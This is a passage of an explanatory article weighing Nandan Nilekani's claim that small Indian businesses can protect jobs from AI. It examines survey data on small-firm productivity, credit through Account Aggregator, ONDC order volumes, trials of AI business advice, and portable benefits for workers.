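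These businesses earn little. In the 2025 survey, value added, meaning sales minus the cost of materials and other purchases, was 156,539 rupees per worker for the year, according to Business Today (2026). That is about 13,000 rupees a month, and it has to cover wages, interest and the owner's income. Regular employees in India earned a little over 20,000 rupees a month on average in 2023–24. Value added per worker grew by 4.5% from the previous survey, and pay per hired worker by 3.9%, according to MoSPI. Consumer prices rose by roughly as much, so there was little or no real gain in either.

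### Small firms and young firms

Economists who study job creation distinguish a firm's size from its age. A tea stall that has had one worker for 30 years is small but creates no new jobs. A software company with four employees that plans to have 40 in two years is also small, but it is young and growing. Statistics that group firms only by size put both in the same category.

The clearest evidence comes from the United States. Nageswaran and Natarajan (2019), in *India's Quest for Jobs*, describe research by John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda, who found that small firms there added jobs faster than large ones because many small firms were new. Among firms of the same age, small firms did not add jobs faster.

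Indian evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Ghani writes that firms less than five years old create over 45% of net new jobs, while the workforce at establishments more than ten years old shrinks by 3.5%. He credits both figures to research from 2014, so AI cannot explain them. Together they would imply that firms aged five to ten create more than half of net new jobs, which would be surprising, so the figures are best treated as rough. Nageswaran and Natarajan cite a database of 27,000 formal firms in which those with the lowest sales added jobs fastest. This supports Nilekani's contrast between big and small companies, but the comparison is by sales rather than age and leaves out informal firms.

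The economist Surjit Bhalla disputes the idea that established employers have stopped creating jobs. Business Today's *'India Inc has created jobs'* (2026) reports his view that salaried employment has grown faster since 2011, but that real wages are under pressure.

Most small Indian firms do not grow. The economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found that the average 40-year-old plant in the United States employs more than seven times as many people as a young one, compared with only about twice as many in India. Informal firms also rarely become formal. Nageswaran and Natarajan quote research by Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer, who found that "few formal firms have ever operated informally". Productive companies tend to start out formal and to have educated founders.

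India has already experienced a version of what Nilekani recommends. Ghani reports that one-person establishments' share of manufacturing employment rose from 19% in 1989 to 39% by 2010. He regards this as a symptom of failure, because manufacturing employment grew without firms becoming larger or more efficient. Nageswaran, who later became the government's chief economic adviser, and Natarajan similarly wrote that India has too many informal entrepreneurs trying to survive and too few who create productive jobs. Firms with fewer than ten workers provide nearly 80% of employment in India, compared with 20–30% in rich countries.

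Nilekani's list of reforms suggests that he wants small firms to become more productive as well as more numerous. Both outcomes will depend on those reforms.

### Simpler rules

Ghani argues that regulation discourages firms from growing because new obligations begin when they reach a certain number of workers. Many states apply extra safety and apprenticeship rules at 50 employees, so an owner with 49 may decide against hiring one more. A company also used to need government permission to lay people off once it had 100 workers, but a new labour code raised that threshold to 300 in November 2025.

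This could matter a great deal to a factory with 49 workers, but it can't be what stops a tailor from hiring her first assistant, because she is far below all of these limits. She is more likely to lack customers or money. Simpler licences and tax returns would save her some time, but Nilekani's two groups of firms need different reforms.

Direct government help also goes mainly to startups, and only to a few of them. The official seed fund has approved money for about 4,100 startups, or fewer than 2% of those recognised. A separate scheme has guaranteed just over 500 loans worth 16.6 billion rupees in total, IANS reported. The loans average 33 million rupees each, which is too large for a business such as a phone repair stall.

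### Account Aggregator and credit

Banks often ask a small borrower for land or other property as security, which shuts out people who have a sound business but no land. Account Aggregator lets a lender look at the borrower's cash flow instead. Suppose a tailor applies for 50,000 rupees:

1. The lender asks to see the past year of her bank transactions.
2. She opens the app of an account aggregator, a company licensed by the Reserve Bank, and approves the request for particular accounts and a fixed period.
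3. Her bank encrypts the records and sends them through the aggregator, which cannot read them.
4. The lender checks how much money comes in each month and how regularly, and decides what she can repay.

India's finance ministry said in September 2025 that the system could reach more than 2.2 billion financial accounts and that 112 million people had linked theirs. Sahamati, the industry's own association, said lenders had made about 885 billion rupees of loans with the system's help by September 2024. These figures include salaried people borrowing for personal reasons, and some borrowers would have got a loan anyway. The system also can't help much with a business that takes cash rather than UPI payments.

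Formal lenders already account for about 80% of the amount unincorporated businesses owe on loans, according to MoSPI. But that figure leaves out businesses that wanted a loan and couldn't get one.

More credit does not necessarily mean more jobs. Abhijit Banerjee, Emily Breza, Esther Duflo and Cynthia Kinnan followed up a randomised trial in Hyderabad in which a lender offered small loans in some neighbourhoods and not in others. Years later, people who already ran a business before the loans arrived had considerably larger businesses than similar people in the other neighbourhoods. The loans did little to help anyone else or turn them into entrepreneurs. A lender with good cash-flow data could therefore do most for employment by finding people who are already entrepreneurs.

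### ONDC and online selling

The Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC) applies UPI's approach to shopping. Amazon runs its website, lists the sellers and usually arranges delivery, while ONDC splits these roles among different companies. When a customer searches for rice in one app, the network passes the search to the apps that sellers use, which return prices. A third company can deliver the order. A grocer therefore doesn't depend on a single marketplace.

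ONDC had processed over 326 million orders by October 2025, and 18.2 million in that month, according to Outlook Business' *Over 2 Lakh Entities Recognised As Startups by Govt So Far*. October averaged nearly 590,000 orders a day, a respectable volume for a network whose pilot began in 2022. But that is fewer than one order for every thousand UPI payments, and many of the orders are taxi rides and metro tickets rather than goods from small shops.

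The average seller gets little business from ONDC, which had about 764,000 registered sellers and service providers in January 2025. Even if none joined afterwards, October's orders would average only 24 each, or less than one a day. That is too few for a grocer to hire an assistant, although a few busy sellers may do far better than the average.

Online orders can also move jobs without adding any. If a customer buys rice through ONDC from a shop across town, the shop around the corner loses the sale. The network adds jobs if it lowers costs, brings in customers from outside the area, or takes business from companies that need fewer workers for each sale.

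### AI agents for small firms

In September Nilekani said that a small business could have "a 24/7 agent" and the best analysis on the internet, according to Free Press Journal's *Nandan Nilekani Says Millions of Small Businesses Could Help India Protect Jobs* (2026). Such an agent could answer customers at night, write product descriptions, chase late payments and suggest what to stock. A shopkeeper has nobody to do this work, which large companies assign to departments. But only 39.4% of unincorporated businesses used the internet in 2025, up from 26.7% in the previous survey.

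Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues tested AI advice in a randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half got a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, and the others got an ordinary business guide. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit.

That average hid a large difference between owners. Results improved by just over 15% for those whose businesses had been doing well before the trial, and got about 8% worse for those whose businesses had been doing badly. The two groups had asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they followed and how they carried them out. Owners of the weaker businesses more often took generic advice, such as cutting prices or spending on advertising, which can easily lose money for a business already short of it.

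This result counts against the hope that AI will help the smallest firms. Many of India's 87 million businesses probably resemble the weaker Kenyan ones, with low earnings and an owner who would rather have a salaried job. Newer models might give more specific advice or warn owners not to cut prices, but the trial's finding about judgement suggests that better advice may not be enough, because owners still have to recognise which advice suits their business.

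A newer trial studied a very different kind of firm, the fast-growing startup. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning showed a random half of 515 startups how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI and earned nearly twice as much revenue as the others. Their demand for outside investment fell by about 40%, and their demand for workers did not rise.

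The trial supports Nilekani's belief that AI can make small companies stronger, but it weakens his job forecast. He expects large companies to cut staff because AI lets fewer people do the same work, but the same tools also let startups grow without hiring. If startups in 2035 need five people each instead of today's ten, a million of them would employ 5 million people rather than 10 million.

### Portable benefits and credentials

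With the portable benefits that Nilekani proposes, a worker could have one account for life, and every employer, delivery app or client that paid her would add a small percentage. Portable credentials would also let her carry her work record. Each employer or training centre would issue a digitally signed certificate, and the next employer could check the signature without calling anyone.

India has started to do this for gig workers. Its Code on Social Security, in force since November 2025, requires platforms such as delivery apps to pay 1–2% of their turnover into a welfare fund, up to 5% of what they pay their workers. If a rider earns 15,000 rupees a month, her platform would have to contribute at most 750 rupees. That could buy basic insurance and a very small pension.

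The customers of a one-person shop will not pay 5% extra for its owner's pension, so either the owner has to pay for it from earnings of perhaps 13,000 rupees a month or the state does. Contributions of 500 rupees a month for each of the 85 million working owners would cost about 510 billion rupees a year. Portable benefits are therefore a sensible reform for people who move between employers, but they do not settle who would pay for the self-employed.

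### Whether small-firm jobs are "AI-proof"

Nilekani also argues that a broad base of small enterprises would spread employment and make the economy more resilient, Prokerala reports. TCS's decision to restructure in 2025 affected more than 12,000 people, whereas 12,000 shopkeepers would each decide separately, and few would eliminate their own jobs. In October he said that firms with three to five people need not be displaced by AI, according to Free Press Journal.

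Nilekani is probably right that AI will not take over most of what a tailor or a tea seller does. But a small business can also lose its customers to AI. A two-person translation bureau may close because its clients switch to a free program, even if its staff are flexible and do varied work. A neighbourhood tutor could lose pupils to an app. Such firms have no manager cutting jobs to meet a cost target, but they still face competition, and they usually have less money than TCS to survive a bad year.

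The more serious objection is that many one-person firms are not really new jobs. Suppose a tea stall earns 600 rupees a day after costs, and a man who cannot find other work opens a second stall beside it. If customers buy the same amount of tea in total, each stall now earns 300. The survey counts one more business and one more worker, but total income has not changed. Economists call this disguised underemployment. Such work would be almost immune to automation, since nobody would pay for software to replace a person who earns so little.

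Owners account for nearly three-quarters of the latest increase in workers in the official figures, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Some of the new owners may have left worse-paid farm work, and women may have started earning from home for the first time. Former RBI deputy governor Michael Patra writes that women hold about a third of the livelihoods in these firms (Patra, in *India Gets a Better Measure of Its Small Businesses*). For both groups, even 13,000 rupees a month from a stall or a sewing machine can be an improvement.

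If the new owners are mostly dividing up existing trade, value added per worker should fall after inflation. If they are serving new customers, it should hold steady or rise. It was roughly flat in the survey for 2025, but most of the surge in self-employment came afterwards. The full survey for 2026 will therefore be a much better test of Nilekani's claim than the number of new firms.
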